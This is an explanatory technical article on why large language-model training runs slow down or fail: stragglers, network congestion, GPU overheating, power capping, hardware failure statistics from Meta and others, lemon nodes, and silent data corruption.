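The researchers then looked for the causes in straggling jobs, meaning those with a slowdown of at least 1.1.

| Cause | How common it was | Gain from a fix in one job |
|---|---|---|
| Overloaded last pipeline stage | At least half of the slowdown in 39.3% of jobs | 9.9% |
| Uneven text lengths | Affected 21.4% of jobs | 23.9% |
| Python garbage collection | No figure | 12.6% |
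| Faulty workers | More than half of the slowdown in 1.7% of jobs | No figure |

The last pipeline stage has the extra work of computing a score for every entry in the model's vocabulary. Larger vocabularies make the imbalance between stages worse. In a test with four stages of nine layers each, computing the scores took more than nine times as long as an ordinary layer, and the last stage's forward pass took 2.07 times as long as the average stage's. Engineers can give the last stage fewer layers, as Meta did for Llama 3, but they can only move whole layers. After manual tuning, the test job ran 9.9% faster, although the last stage's forward pass still took 1.55 times as long as the others'.

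ByteDance filled each micro-batch with texts up to a fixed total number of tokens, but attention work grows with the square of each text's length. One text of 32,000 tokens needs 32 times as much attention work as 32 texts of 1,000 tokens, although the total number of tokens is the same. The replica that receives the longest texts finishes last, and this can be a different replica in every step.

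To even out the work, Lin and colleagues predicted the computing time from the text lengths and redistributed the texts among the replicas. Throughput rose by 23.9% in a job with texts of up to 32,000 tokens. The prototype may need more memory because some replicas receive more tokens than before, and it leaves imbalances inside each replica's pipeline. *WLB-LLM* (2025) describes a way to reduce these imbalances by packing short documents into longer micro-batches that each take as much work as one long document. For context parallelism, it divides each document so that every GPU in the group has an equal share of the work.

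Python's garbage collection frees memory that a program no longer needs, but it can pause the program for hundreds of milliseconds. During a pause, the GPU receives no new work for the forward pass. The backward pass is unaffected because C++ code launches it. Each process pauses at its own time, so the delays add up across the job. If each process pauses at random once every 500 steps, about 23% of steps contain a pause with 128 processes, and 98% do with 2,048. If all the processes pause in the same step, only 0.2% of steps contain a pause.

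ByteDance's engineers turned off automatic garbage collection and made all workers collect at the same time. In a job with 128 replicas, collecting every 500 steps improved performance by 12.6%. But few jobs at ByteDance use this fix, because users have to find a suitable interval for each job. If the interval is too long, the job can run out of memory and crash, while a short interval causes unnecessary pauses.

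To see how often faulty machines were to blame, the researchers evened out only the slowest 3% of workers in each job. Only 1.7% of straggling jobs recovered more than half of their lost time this way. Those jobs had an average slowdown of 3.04, compared with 1.28 for straggling jobs in general, so faulty machines were rare but slowed jobs far more than usual.

Hardware may be a somewhat larger problem than these figures suggest. The method cannot reliably detect a slow GPU inside a tensor-parallel or context-parallel group, because the other GPUs in the group slow down with it. The study also excludes many jobs, mostly because their records were incomplete or damaged. It covers 38% of the large training jobs in the cluster and 56% of their GPU-hours.

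### Slowdowns that come and go

Other stragglers appear in the middle of a run and later recover. In *GREYHOUND* (2025; earlier version titled *Falcon*, 2024), Wu, Wang and colleagues studied these slowdowns in a production cluster of more than 10,000 GPUs, where jobs share the network and sometimes the same nodes. They ran many small, identical training jobs to test different parts of the cluster and examined the records of 27 large jobs from July 2024.

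| Jobs | Slow jobs | Causes | Average length of a slowdown | Average delay to the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 392 jobs on one node, 4 GPUs each | 6 (1.5%) | Competition for the CPU in 4, degraded GPUs in 2 | 10 minutes | 11.8% |
| 107 jobs on four nodes, 8 GPUs in total | 43 (40%) | Network congestion in 42, competition for the CPU in 1 | 24 minutes | 15.5% |
| 27 jobs on 512 to 1,024 GPUs | 16 (59%) | Network congestion in 13, congestion and degraded GPUs in 3 | 72 minutes | 34.6% |

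The four-node test jobs ran for about five hours, compared with 70 to 90 minutes for the one-node jobs. The longer jobs had more time to run into a slowdown, so the percentages are not directly comparable.

Several problems can affect a large job at once. In a 1,024-GPU job, network congestion cut throughput by 80% after about an hour. About 20 minutes later, while the network was still congested, a GPU overheated and throughput fell to a tenth of its normal level.

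Restarting on other machines can cost more time than a short slowdown would. Greyhound therefore begins with the cheapest response and moves to a more expensive one only if the problem continues:

1. Wait for the slowdown to end.
2. Give the slower replicas fewer micro-batches.
3. Swap the roles of nodes so that a congested link carries less data.
4. Save a checkpoint and restart on healthy machines.

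It moves on when the time already lost equals the cost of the next response:

number of slow steps × (slow step time − normal step time) ≥ cost of the next response

For example, if a step takes 6.6 seconds instead of 6.0 and swapping nodes would take one minute, Greyhound would swap them after 100 slow steps, or 11 minutes, when the lost time also reaches one minute. Greyhound does not need to predict how long the slowdown will last.

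Redistributing micro-batches helps when one replica computes slowly. Suppose four replicas process eight micro-batches each, and one works at half speed. The slow replica needs 16 units of time while the others need 8. If it processes five micro-batches and the others process nine each, the step takes 10 units. The software weights the gradients to account for the uneven split, so training gives the same result. In a test with one slow replica out of four, redistribution cut the step time from 1.31 to 0.83 seconds. It cannot help if all the replicas are equally slow.

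Swapping nodes reduces the delay from a congested link by moving pipeline traffic onto it in place of gradient sums. Gradient sums can exceed tens of gigabytes per step, while pipeline transfers usually need only tens or hundreds of megabytes for each GPU.

Wu and colleagues tested the complete system by causing 12 slowdowns in a job on 256 H800 GPUs. Throughput fell from 37.4 to 18.9 steps per minute without Greyhound, but only to 29.8 with it. The test shows that the responses work on known kinds of slowdown, but because the researchers chose how often the slowdowns occurred and how severe they were, it does not show how much time the responses would save in production jobs.

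### Imbalance or hardware?

The two studies seem to disagree about whether computation or communication causes most delays, partly because their clusters differed. ByteDance's cluster ran only language-model training, had spare network capacity and gave each large job its own servers. Health checks had also removed many bad machines. In the shared cluster, traffic from other jobs could slow a training run even when all its hardware worked properly.

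The methods also detect different problems. Greyhound looks for changes in a job's step time, so it misses work that was uneven from the start. ByteDance's method compares workers with one another, so it can detect this imbalance. The ByteDance study also covers 562 jobs on at least 512 GPUs, compared with 27 in the Greyhound study. ByteDance's results are therefore better evidence of how much imbalance slows training, at least on a dedicated cluster.

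Degraded GPUs were uncommon in both studies, but how common they are depends on how well a company screens its machines. *Guard* (Liu, Patni and colleagues, 2026) describes a cluster at Amazon where nodes passed the standard tests and then ran slowly in training. With those tests alone, MFU averaged 5%. Adding a performance test of each node raised it to 10%, monitoring nodes during training to 14%, and a more thorough performance test to 17%. In the production run, average step time fell from 17 to 10 seconds after the engineers introduced the full system. Differences in step time between runs fell from 20% to 1%.

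Short tests can miss slow nodes because they mainly check that the hardware works. If a GPU's network card fails, for example, NCCL sends its data through another GPU's card without raising an alarm. A connection test still succeeds, but one card carries twice the traffic. Fixing this shortened a training step at Amazon from 8.7 to 8.4 seconds. Some slow nodes had healthy hardware but poor settings, and the right CPU configuration increased training speed by up to 15%.

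Amazon's figures suggest that slow nodes can reduce throughput more than uneven workloads do on a poorly screened cluster, although the figures do not separate the gains by cause and an MFU of 17% is still low. Where screening works well and the network has spare capacity, as at ByteDance, engineers probably have more to gain from dividing the work evenly.

Amazon's engineers also act faster on larger slowdowns. If a node slows training by about 10%, they wait until the next checkpoint to deal with it. If the slowdown reaches 20%, they restart the job at once with a replacement node.

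### Heat

GPUs lower their clock speed to avoid overheating. Liu and colleagues give an example of four GPUs at different temperatures. The two at 50 and 60°C ran at 1.93 gigahertz, and the one at 69°C ran at 1.78. The one at 77°C did not fail, but it ran at only 1.38 gigahertz, more than a quarter slower than the two coolest.

A GPU's position in the server affects its temperature. In the H200 servers that *Characterizing the Efficiency of Distributed Training* (2025) examines, air flows from front to back, so the GPUs at the rear receive air that the others have warmed. The rear GPUs were up to 27% hotter and lowered their clock speeds more often. Overlapping communication with computation raised peak temperatures further. In some runs with many pipeline stages, the extra heat reduced the benefit of overlapping or made training slower.

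The researchers tried putting hot and cool GPUs in separate pipeline stages and giving the cool stages more layers. For a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, putting 21 layers on each cool stage and 19 on each hot one improved efficiency by 4%. For GPT-3, a split of 13 and 11 reduced efficiency by 7%. GPT-3 had fewer layers per stage, so moving even one layer changed the balance too much.

A hot GPU can also slow the cooler ones while they are still computing. Kurzynski, Aga and Wu (2025), in *Lit Silicon*, observed this in servers with eight AMD MI300X GPUs. The cooler GPUs finished their work sooner and started the next exchange early, but the exchange could not finish until the hottest GPU joined. Until then, it used some of the resources that the cooler GPUs needed to continue computing. Adjusting each GPU's power limit separately improved performance by up to 6% or reduced power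 use by up to 4%.

During Llama 3 training in 2024, throughput varied by 1–2% over the day because higher midday temperatures affected the GPUs' clock speeds, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. The loss was small compared with the slowdowns from a badly overheated GPU, but it applied to all 16,384 GPUs.

### Power limits

Power limits create stragglers when they slow some of a job's GPUs more than others. Ardestani and colleagues (2026) found that Meta could not let individual GPUs and racks manage their own power settings in large training jobs. A rack that cut its power to stay within a local limit would hold back GPUs in racks that had power to spare.

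Reducing power slightly on every GPU in a job therefore works better than reducing it sharply on a few. Suppose a job has 1,000 GPUs running at 1,000 watts each, and Meta needs to save 10 kilowatts. Taking 10 watts from each GPU would slow the job by less than 1%. Taking 100 watts from each of 100 GPUs would save the same amount directly, but Meta's projections imply that a GPU is about 7% slower at 900 watts than at 1,000. The other 900 GPUs would wait for the slower ones and would also use less power.

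Meta's control system, Dimmer, follows this principle as far as the electrical equipment allows. When the load on a power device reaches 97% of its limit, Dimmer gradually lowers the power limits of the GPUs that the device supplies. It averages measurements over seven seconds to avoid reacting to brief peaks. A large job can extend over many power devices, and a cut at one can slow the entire job, so Dimmer reduces power for smaller, less important jobs first.

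A hotter GPU may run more slowly than a cooler one at the same power, so equal power limits do not guarantee equal speeds. The separate limits in the AMD servers could therefore help, because they brought the GPUs' speeds closer together. Uncoordinated limits can increase the differences in speed.

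## Which hardware fails and how it stops a run

A failed GPU stops the run, rather than just lengthening every step as a slow one does. The fault can be as small as two wrong bits in memory, a loose contact or a bug in a drive's firmware.

### From one fault to a full stop

A GPU keeps its part of the model in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips next to the processor. An error-correcting code (ECC), made of extra bits stored with the data, lets the hardware repair a single flipped bit. If two bits flip together, the hardware can detect the error but cannot repair it. On recent NVIDIA GPUs, three things then happen:

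1. The driver terminates the processes that use the faulty address, so the wrong data cannot spread.
2. It marks the affected block of memory as unusable.
3. At the next reset, the GPU replaces the faulty row of memory with one of 512 spare rows.

NVIDIA designed this procedure to spare applications that the error has not affected, but it does not save a training job, because the terminated process is one of the job's ranks and all the others depend on it. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke et al., 2025) describes a case from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. At 2:08 a.m. on 6 November 2024, an H100 reported an uncorrectable error. Eleven seconds later, a job that had been running for almost 23 hours ended, and the node could not accept new jobs for another 19 hours.

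Other faults leave the GPU's memory intact but cut the GPU off from the CPU, which it communicates with over the PCIe bus. If a GPU sits loosely in its socket, or repeated heating and cooling has damaged the contacts, the driver may report that the GPU has "fallen off the bus". Someone then has to reset the GPU or restart the node. A lock-up in the kernel, the core of the operating system, also leaves healthy GPUs without new work. Salpekar and colleagues found that such lock-ups were usually temporary and that restarting the server fixed them. They also traced a growing number of failures to a firmware bug that switched SSDs to read-only mode. Any process that has to save a file on such a drive fails.

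Failed links are harder to recognise. GPUs can read and write each other's memory directly over NVLink. If the link or the other GPU fails, these operations often stall without returning a clear error code, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a bug in NCCL 2.27 that prevented network card failures from appearing as errors, so the job hung until a watchdog timer in the training software ended it.

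A training run can continue after a network link fails if the software can use another path. *An Efficient, Reliable and Observable Collective Communication Library* (2025) describes software that switches to a backup connection after a timeout. In a production cluster of 24,000 GPUs, idle GPU time fell by nearly 90% after the operators introduced this feature.

### What stopped two of Meta's runs

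Meta has published the causes of unexpected interruptions in two large training jobs. The Llama 3 run had 419 interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s. A later job on about 32,000 GPUs, which Salpekar and colleagues describe, had 678.

| Cause | Llama 3 | Later job | Llama 3, per million GPU-hours | Later job, per million GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 (35.3%) | 50 (7.4%) | 7.0 | 0.9 |
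| HBM | 72 (17.2%) | 155 (22.9%) | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| PCIe device | Not listed | 122 (18.0%) | – | 2.2 |
| Kernel fault or system reboot | Not listed | 77 (11.4%) | – | 1.4 |
| NCCL watchdog timeout | 7 (1.7%) | 61 (9.0%) | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Software bug | 54 (12.9%) | 48 (7.1%) | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| Host maintenance | 32 (7.6%) | 42 (6.2%) | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Network switch or cable | 35 (8.4%) | 36 (5.3%) | 1.6 | 0.6 |
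| SSD | 3 (0.7%) | 30 (4.4%) | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Other | 68 (16.2%) | 57 (8.4%) | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| Total | 419 | 678 | 19.7 | 12.0 |

The rates for the later job are estimates. Salpekar and colleagues report an average of 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, or 12 per million GPU-hours if each server holds eight GPUs. If their average includes planned interruptions, the true rates in the last column are lower.

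The Llama 3 paper attributes 30.1% of unexpected interruptions to faulty GPUs, but its count of 148 out of 419 is 35.3%. The mistake is probably in the percentage, because the counts add up to 419 while the printed percentages add up to only 94.9%. The same mistake affects the paper's statement that GPU problems caused 58.7% of unexpected interruptions, which is 64% according to the counts.

Faulty GPUs interrupted the later job about an eighth as often per GPU-hour as they interrupted Llama 3's. Salpekar and colleagues credit this to earlier work on specific kinds of failure and to the quick removal of misbehaving GPUs. Part of the drop may come from differences in how failures were categorized, because the later job's PCIe category includes GPUs that reported uncorrectable errors. But counting all 122 PCIe interruptions as GPU faults would raise the later job's rate only to 3.0 per million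 GPU-hours, less than half of Llama 3's.

HBM failures became the most common cause of interruptions, even though they stopped the job slightly less often per GPU-hour than before. Their share grew because other failures declined faster overall, although SSD failures and timeouts became more frequent.

### Why a timeout is a symptom

A watchdog timeout occurs when a rank has waited several minutes for a collective operation to finish. The rank that reports it is often healthy. The cause may be a failed network link, or another rank that got stuck loading data and never joined the operation. A programming error can also cause a timeout if it makes ranks start their collective operations in different orders, so that they wait for each other.

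Kokolis and colleagues list twelve common symptoms of failure and whether each can originate in the user's program, the system software or the hardware. Most can originate in only one or two of these areas, but NCCL timeouts and failures of system services can originate in any of the three. Meta's Llama 3 table accordingly lists timeouts under "unknown". The increase in timeouts from 7 to 61 therefore does not mean that the network became less reliable, and the rate of switch and cable faults fell by more than half.

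Other categories are also less precise than they appear. In the two research clusters that Kokolis and colleagues studied, the software attributed a failure to a component if a health check had detected a problem from ten minutes before the job ended to five minutes after. The most common entry in both clusters was a node that had stopped responding with no health check to explain it. One fault can also trigger several alarms. In 43% of PCIe errors on one cluster and 63% on the other, the driver also reported that a GPU had fallen off the bus. Small differences between the shares of two causes may therefore reflect how a company labels failures.

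### Why larger jobs stop more often

Suppose that each GPU, together with its share of the server and network, causes an interruption once every *M* hours on average. If interruptions are equally likely at any time, the chance that one GPU causes none in *t* hours is *e*^(−*t*/*M*). A job on *N* GPUs continues only if none of them causes an interruption, so

chance of no interruption in *t* hours = (*e*^(−*t*/*M*))^*N* = *e*^(−*Nt*/*M*)

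This is the same formula with *M*/*N* in place of *M*, so for the whole job

MTBI = *M*/*N*

With *M* = 50,000 hours, a single GPU would run for 5.7 years between interruptions. A job on 1,024 GPUs would stop every 49 hours, one on 16,384 every 3.1 hours and one on 100,000 every 30 minutes. The 16,384-GPU job would have about a 0.04% chance of running for a full day without an interruption.

The rule also applies to single components. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that if links between network cards and switches last five years on average, the first link failure in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would probably come within half an hour. With one such link per GPU, the formula gives 26 minutes.

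The rule depends on four assumptions:

- The failure rate does not change as the hardware ages.
- Faults are independent. If one power failure takes down 50 servers, the job stops once, not 50 times.
- Every fault stops the whole job.
- A larger job uses hardware and software of the same average quality and puts the same load on them.

The GPUs do not all have to be equally reliable. Their failure rates add up, so *M* depends only on the average rate.

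### How well the rule fits

Kokolis and colleagues tested this relationship on two Meta research clusters with A100 GPUs, RSC-1 with 16,000 and RSC-2 with 8,000. They used jobs on more than 128 GPUs to estimate each cluster's failure rate. RSC-1 had 6.50 failures per 1,000 node-days (one node running for one day is a node-day), and RSC-2 had 2.34. With eight GPUs per node, the rule gives these times to failure:

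| GPUs in the job | RSC-1 | RSC-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 29 hours | 80 hours |
| 4,096 | 7.2 hours | 20 hours |
| 16,384 | 1.8 hours | 5.0 hours |
| 131,072 | 14 minutes | 38 minutes |

The observed times between failures on RSC-1 closely matched the predictions for jobs on 32 to 4,096 GPUs. The largest of these jobs ran for about 10 hours between failures, somewhat longer than predicted. Smaller jobs fit the predictions less well. The paper reports 47.7 days between failures for jobs on eight GPUs, while the RSC-1 failure rate predicts 154. Kokolis and colleagues attribute such differences mainly to experiments that caused several related node failures.

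The paper reports a time to failure of 7.9 hours for jobs on 1,024 GPUs, which is probably a mistake. The failure rate in the same paper gives 29 hours, and jobs four times as large lasted longer than 7.9 hours.

The two clusters had the same basic design, but RSC-1 failed nearly three times as often. Its operators also replaced GPUs about three times as often, possibly because its jobs strained the GPUs more. RSC-1's failure rate also varied over time, between about 2.5 and 17.5 failures per 1,000 node-days. At those rates, a job on 16,384 GPUs would stop every 4.7 hours in a good month and every 40 minutes in a bad one.

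Each peak had a different cause. A driver bug caused the one in late 2023, and problems with network links on a few nodes caused the one in early summer 2024. In spring 2024, failures seemed to increase after engineers added a health check for storage connections, as often happens when a new check detects existing problems. A failure rate measured over a few weeks therefore poorly predicts the rate over a run of several months.

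Projections beyond the tested job sizes are also uncertain. If failures rose in proportion to the number of GPUs, the rate that Salpekar and colleagues measured on 32,000 GPUs would mean a stop about every 50 minutes on 100,000. They expect a failure every 18 minutes at that size, which would be an almost ninefold increase in the failure rate for a job about three times as large. The larger job may depend on newer machines or on network equipment that the smaller one did not need.

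### Lemon nodes

Some nodes fail far more often than others. Kokolis and colleagues call a node a lemon if it repeatedly causes jobs to fail but passes the usual health checks. Lemons are especially disruptive because the scheduler keeps assigning them new jobs. In one extreme case, a job on 1,024 GPUs restarted 35 times after a node failure and pushed other jobs off their GPUs 548 times.

Researchers used to exclude suspicious nodes from their own jobs, but these exclusions were a poor guide because they covered many nodes and did not correlate strongly with failures. Kokolis and colleagues instead combined several records for each node over 28 days, including the number of different GPU errors, repair tickets and failed jobs, and set the thresholds by hand.

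The method found 40 lemons, 24 on RSC-1 and 16 on RSC-2, and more than 85% of them failed a later test. GPUs accounted for 28% of the defects, the servers' ordinary memory for 21% and PCIe for 15%. The lemons made up 1.2% of RSC-1's nodes but were involved in 13% of its daily jobs. After the engineers began removing lemons, the failure rate of jobs on 512 or more GPUs fell from 14% to 4%.

Large jobs benefit most because they are almost certain to include a lemon. If 1.2% of nodes are lemons and the scheduler places jobs at random, a job on 64 nodes has a 54% chance of including at least one, and a job on 512 nodes has a 99.8% chance. In Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs, all 37 interruptions from numerical errors, including silent ones, came from seven hosts.

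### Are newer GPUs more reliable?

Cui and colleagues compared 448 A100s and 608 H100s on Delta, which ran similar workloads at similar temperatures. The A100 data covers 895 days and the H100 data only 146, so the last column of this table shows how many errors the H100s would have had at the A100s' rate.

| Error | A100, 9.6 million GPU-hours | H100, 2.1 million GPU-hours | H100 at the A100 rate |
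|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrectable memory error | 34 | 24 | 7 |
| Failed replacement of a memory row | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| NVLink error | 1,922 | 0 | 420 |
| GPU system processor error | 3,857 | 3 | 840 |
| GPU fallen off the bus | 10 | 0 | 2 |

The H100s had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU-hour as the A100s, mostly because each H100 has 96 gigabytes of memory and each A100 has 40. Per gigabyte, the H100's rate was only about a third higher. The number of spare rows did not grow with the memory, and Cui and colleagues attribute the eight failed row replacements to GPUs running out of spares.

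The other hardware improved. The GPU system processor, a small chip that takes over some of the driver's work, was a major source of failures on the A100s but caused almost none on the H100s. NVLink errors disappeared. These differences are too large to be due to chance, although newer drivers probably account for part of them. The H100s also had no bus failures, but this is much weaker evidence of improvement because only about two were expected.

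Cui and colleagues studied H100s built into NVIDIA's GH200 modules, where the GPU and CPU are more closely connected than in an ordinary H100 server. Their memory result also rests on only 24 errors. On Delta, an H100 had an uncorrectable memory error about every 89,000 hours, while HBM faults interrupted Meta's later job once every 365,000 GPU-hours. The H100's memory may therefore be more reliable in a carefully screened cluster than Delta's first few months suggest. There is much more data on the A100's memory. *Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors* (2025) covers 67.8 million GPU-hours on 10,693 A100s in three supercomputers.

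### Seventy-two GPUs on one set of links

Most published evidence on the GB200 and GB300 comes from companies' accounts of their own clusters. These accounts suggest that NVLink has become a more important source of failures as its domains have grown.

*Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) describes a GB300 NVL72 rack with 18 switch chips. Each of the 72 GPUs has one connection to every chip, for a total of 1,296 connections, so a fault in one chip can affect all 72 GPUs. In Meta's two-rack version of the GB200 system, presented at the Hot Chips processor conference (2025), some of these connections run through cables between the racks.

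Meta monitors more than 600,000 NVLink links, according to ServerNews' *Десятки тысяч ускорителей NVIDIA простаивают в суперкластере Meta, ожидая отказа рабочих чипов* (2026), a Russian report on Meta's Prometheus cluster. At 1,296 links per domain, that would be about 33,000 GPUs, so the figure may cover only part of the cluster. NVLink adds a checksum to the data it sends and repeats a transfer if the checksum is wrong. At Meta, even a small loss of signal quality caused links to go through this recovery repeatedly.

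A single failed GPU could also interrupt training across a whole rack, so Meta uses 64 of the 72 GPUs in each domain and keeps the other eight as hot spares. Kokolis and colleagues had expected that with systems like the GB200, engineers would have to repair whole racks rather than individual servers.

Two smaller clusters also had trouble with NVLink. Most of the NVLink faults in the Beam run came from failed switches, while power faults caused most of the node failures. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports that NVLink errors made up 29.4% of failures in a 504-GPU cluster. In the ByteDance data it uses for comparison, NVLink errors made up 1.7%, and memory errors were the most common at 38.9%. However, the 29.4% is only five errors out of about 17, and the study counted only faults with an NVIDIA error code, so it cannot show how much more often NVLink fails in newer systems.

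### New machines and new firmware

Hardware often fails most when it is new. Engineers describe this with a bathtub curve, in which the failure rate starts high as weak parts break, stays low for years and rises again as the hardware wears out. During Delta's test period, a critical GPU error occurred somewhere in the system every 0.15 hours. In regular operation, after engineers had replaced parts and fixed software, the interval was 1.4 hours on the A100 nodes. The rule *M*/*N* assumes a constant failure rate, so it can greatly overestimate the time between failures on a new cluster if *M* comes from an older one.

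ServerNews reports an even steeper fall at Prometheus. In the first phase, Meta had about 1,000 interruptions a day for every 8,000 GPUs, or one every 86 seconds. A year later, it had about 11 a day. The later rate works out to one interruption every 17,500 GPU-hours, but *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) reports an MTBI of about 47,000 GPU-hours for training Meta's Muse Wonder models. The two figures probably cover different jobs or count interruptions differently.

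Operators can find many weak parts before training begins by running the machines under heavy load, a practice known as burn-in. Meta tests complete racks this way to find unreliable NVLink connections. While Meta was setting up its RSC-1 cluster, faulty links between servers reduced network bandwidth by as much as 50 to 75%. The switches were slow to treat a poor link as broken, so they kept using it and had to resend data. In a test on 512 GPUs where engineers deliberately introduced errors, bandwidth stayed much higher with adaptive routing, which sends traffic around bad or crowded links.

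Burn-in cannot remove a bug that every machine shares, but a software or firmware update may. For example, a driver update fixed a fault in the GPU system processor on Meta's research clusters. After the Muse Wonder runs, changes at Prometheus that included firmware fixes raised the MTBI from about 47,000 to more than 54,000 GPU-hours.

Installing such fixes on a large fleet can take weeks. *Even the fastest AI clusters can be held back* (Vashishtha, 2026) describes a firmware update that stopped automatically after six days because too many hosts in one zone had not restarted properly. A known hardware fault had frozen those hosts hours before the update reached them. The engineers changed the automatic check to ignore hosts that were unhealthy before the update, resumed the update, and finished nine days later.

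Large jobs remain exposed until a firmware update reaches every host. If 5% of hosts still have the old firmware, a job on 2,048 randomly chosen nodes includes about 100 of them. The updates also interrupt training. During the Llama 3 run, automated maintenance, including firmware and kernel upgrades, stopped the job about once a day.

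## Hardware errors that raise no alarm

A defective chip can also keep working but return wrong numbers without reporting an error, and the job continues with them. This is called silent data corruption (SDC). Engineers may notice it hours or days later, or never.

### How a chip returns a wrong number

The error-correcting code in a GPU's memory can only detect changes to a number after it is stored. If an arithmetic circuit produces a wrong number, the memory stores it without reporting an error.

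Most silent hardware errors in large training runs come from defects in individual chips. A transistor can be stuck at 0 or 1, or a worn part can slow a signal so much that the circuit reads it too early. Slow signals may cause errors only at certain voltages, clock speeds or temperatures (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, *LLM-PRISM*, 2026).

Some defects also depend on the data. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. One of them multiplied 32-bit matrices wrongly only when the inputs lay in certain ranges. Memory error counts, temperatures and clock speeds looked the same as on healthy GPUs. Many of the defects developed with use. Tests before deployment caught only 25% of ByteDance's confirmed cases, and 40% appeared about a year after deployment.

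The damage depends on which bits are wrong. BF16, a common 16-bit training format, has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent (the number's scale) and seven for its digits. Flipping the last digit bit of 0.01 changes it by less than 1%. Flipping the top exponent bit turns it into about 3.4 × 10³⁶. In a number between 1 and 2, the same flip produces a NaN ("not a number"), the code for an undefined result. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) reports that flipping single bits during matrix multiplications measurably affected training only when the bits were in the exponent.

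### How one error reaches every replica

Suppose that 128 replicas compute a gradient of 0.01 for the same weight, and a defect turns one of these values into 3.4 × 10³⁶. The all-reduce averages the values, so every replica receives the same wrong gradient of about 2.7 × 10³⁴ and makes the same wrong update. Their weights still match, so comparing them afterwards cannot reveal which GPU produced the error.

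A common safeguard called gradient clipping can make the step useless. It measures the overall size of the gradients, known as the norm, and scales them down if the norm exceeds a threshold:

clipped gradient = gradient × threshold ÷ norm

The norm calculation squares each gradient. The square of 2.7 × 10³⁴ is too large for a 32-bit number, so the norm becomes infinite and the formula sets every gradient to zero. Altenbernd and colleagues observed this on a single GPU and point out that in a large job it would discard the work of all replicas. One such step would have wasted 27 GPU-hours in Llama 3's training. The optimizer would still have changed the weights, using only its running average of earlier gradients.

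A NaN can do more damage, because any sum that includes it is also a NaN. Without a check, one NaN can spread to all the weights. A small error in one replica shrinks in the exchange, because averaging divides it by the number of replicas.

### What engineers see

Corruption can look like a software bug. In one case at ByteDance, a GPU made an error while assigning tokens to the experts of a mixture-of-experts model. The job crashed later because of a size mismatch between two pieces of data, and the error message pointed to code that was correct.

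In another case, the loss, which measures the model's prediction error, spiked. Engineers restarted the job from the same checkpoint until they had ten runs. Six of them had spikes, and the later spikes came at different steps from the first ones. A bug in the code would usually have failed at the same point each time, so the engineers suspected the hardware and took the affected nodes offline.

Hardware errors often leave no visible sign. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) studied 15 servers that had failed a cloud provider's tests because of silent corruption. They paired each one with a healthy server and trained identical models on both, using software that gave exactly the same results on any healthy machine, so any difference came from the defect.

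To measure the errors separately, researchers repeatedly replaced a defective server's results with those of a healthy server. On the worst server, 2.9% of the values in the attention layers' forward pass were wrong. The resulting error in the gradients never exceeded 5.1% of their norm.

Without these corrections, the loss curves in pre-training were still almost identical, but the weights drifted apart. They drifted at similar rates on most servers, whether errors were frequent or rare, which suggests that training itself magnified small initial differences. The drift did not necessarily make the models worse. When the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on question-answering tasks, most defective servers produced about the same accuracy as healthy ones, and the answers differed no more than they did when the training data was shuffled differently.

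However, a loss spike near the end of fine-tuning left one model with 0% accuracy on a reading test, compared with 91% for the model fine-tuned on the healthy server. Other runs had earlier spikes and recovered.

### Simulating permanent defects

Real defective machines are scarce, so Tyagi and colleagues simulated defects in four steps:

1. They took the circuit design of NVIDIA's H100, fixed individual points at 0 or 1 in a simulator, and recorded which outputs changed and how. This produced more than 6,000 error patterns.
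2. They kept the patterns that got past the chip's own error detection.
3. They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on 16 GPUs, while software inserted these patterns into one GPU's calculations. The errors occurred in anything from 0.1% of steps to every step.
4. They compared each finished model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, with that of a model trained without errors.

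The study includes 7,664 complete training runs. These are the results for the smaller model, with 124 million parameters:

| Number format | Perplexity within 1% of normal | Perplexity changed | Run crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 72% | 11% | 17% |
| BF16 | 67% | 6% | 27% |
| FP8 | 58% | 0.5% | 42% |

Errors in up to 1% of steps had no measurable effect on perplexity. When 5% or more of steps had errors, some runs became much worse. With FP16 and an error in every step, the median perplexity was almost normal at 28.6, but 5% of runs ended above 192. Some models with nearly normal perplexity still did worse on language tests.

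Tyagi and colleagues call FP8 the most resilient format because nearly all the FP8 runs that finished had normal perplexity. But FP8 also had the most crashes, so "resilient" describes only the runs that finished. In FP16 and BF16, more runs finished with a damaged model, which is harder to notice than a crash.

Standard training software skips a step if the loss is NaN. This has saved many runs, but it cannot catch errors that produce incorrect finite numbers.

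Researchers disagree about which calculations need the most protection. In LLM-PRISM, errors in the forward pass were among the most harmful, while errors in the weight gradients mostly corrected themselves. Altenbernd and colleagues found the forward pass fairly robust and the backward pass far more sensitive. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect of forward-pass errors depends on where they occur, and that errors in the queries and keys, which attention uses to relate tokens, caused lasting deviations.

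The choice of simulated errors may explain part of the disagreement. Altenbernd and colleagues flipped single bits, and LLM-PRISM gave single-bit errors extra weight. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) found in a large simulation of GPU circuits that single-bit flips were a minority of errors. Real defects may also affect other circuits. Zheng and colleagues tested four GPUs that had made errors in matrix multiplication, and all four gave correct results in the 16-bit tensor-core formats. None of the simulations tested a model near frontier size, so their percentages are poor estimates of the risk in a large run.

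### Why it costs more time than a crash

When a crash stops a job, engineers know at once and can usually resume from the latest checkpoint. With silent corruption, they first have to notice the problem, then find the faulty machine and a checkpoint from before the error.

These errors can take a long time to notice. When Zheng and colleagues deliberately inserted errors, monitoring the loss caught only 16% of them, after an average of 127 steps. At 20 seconds per step, as in Meta's largest jobs, 127 steps would take about 42 minutes.

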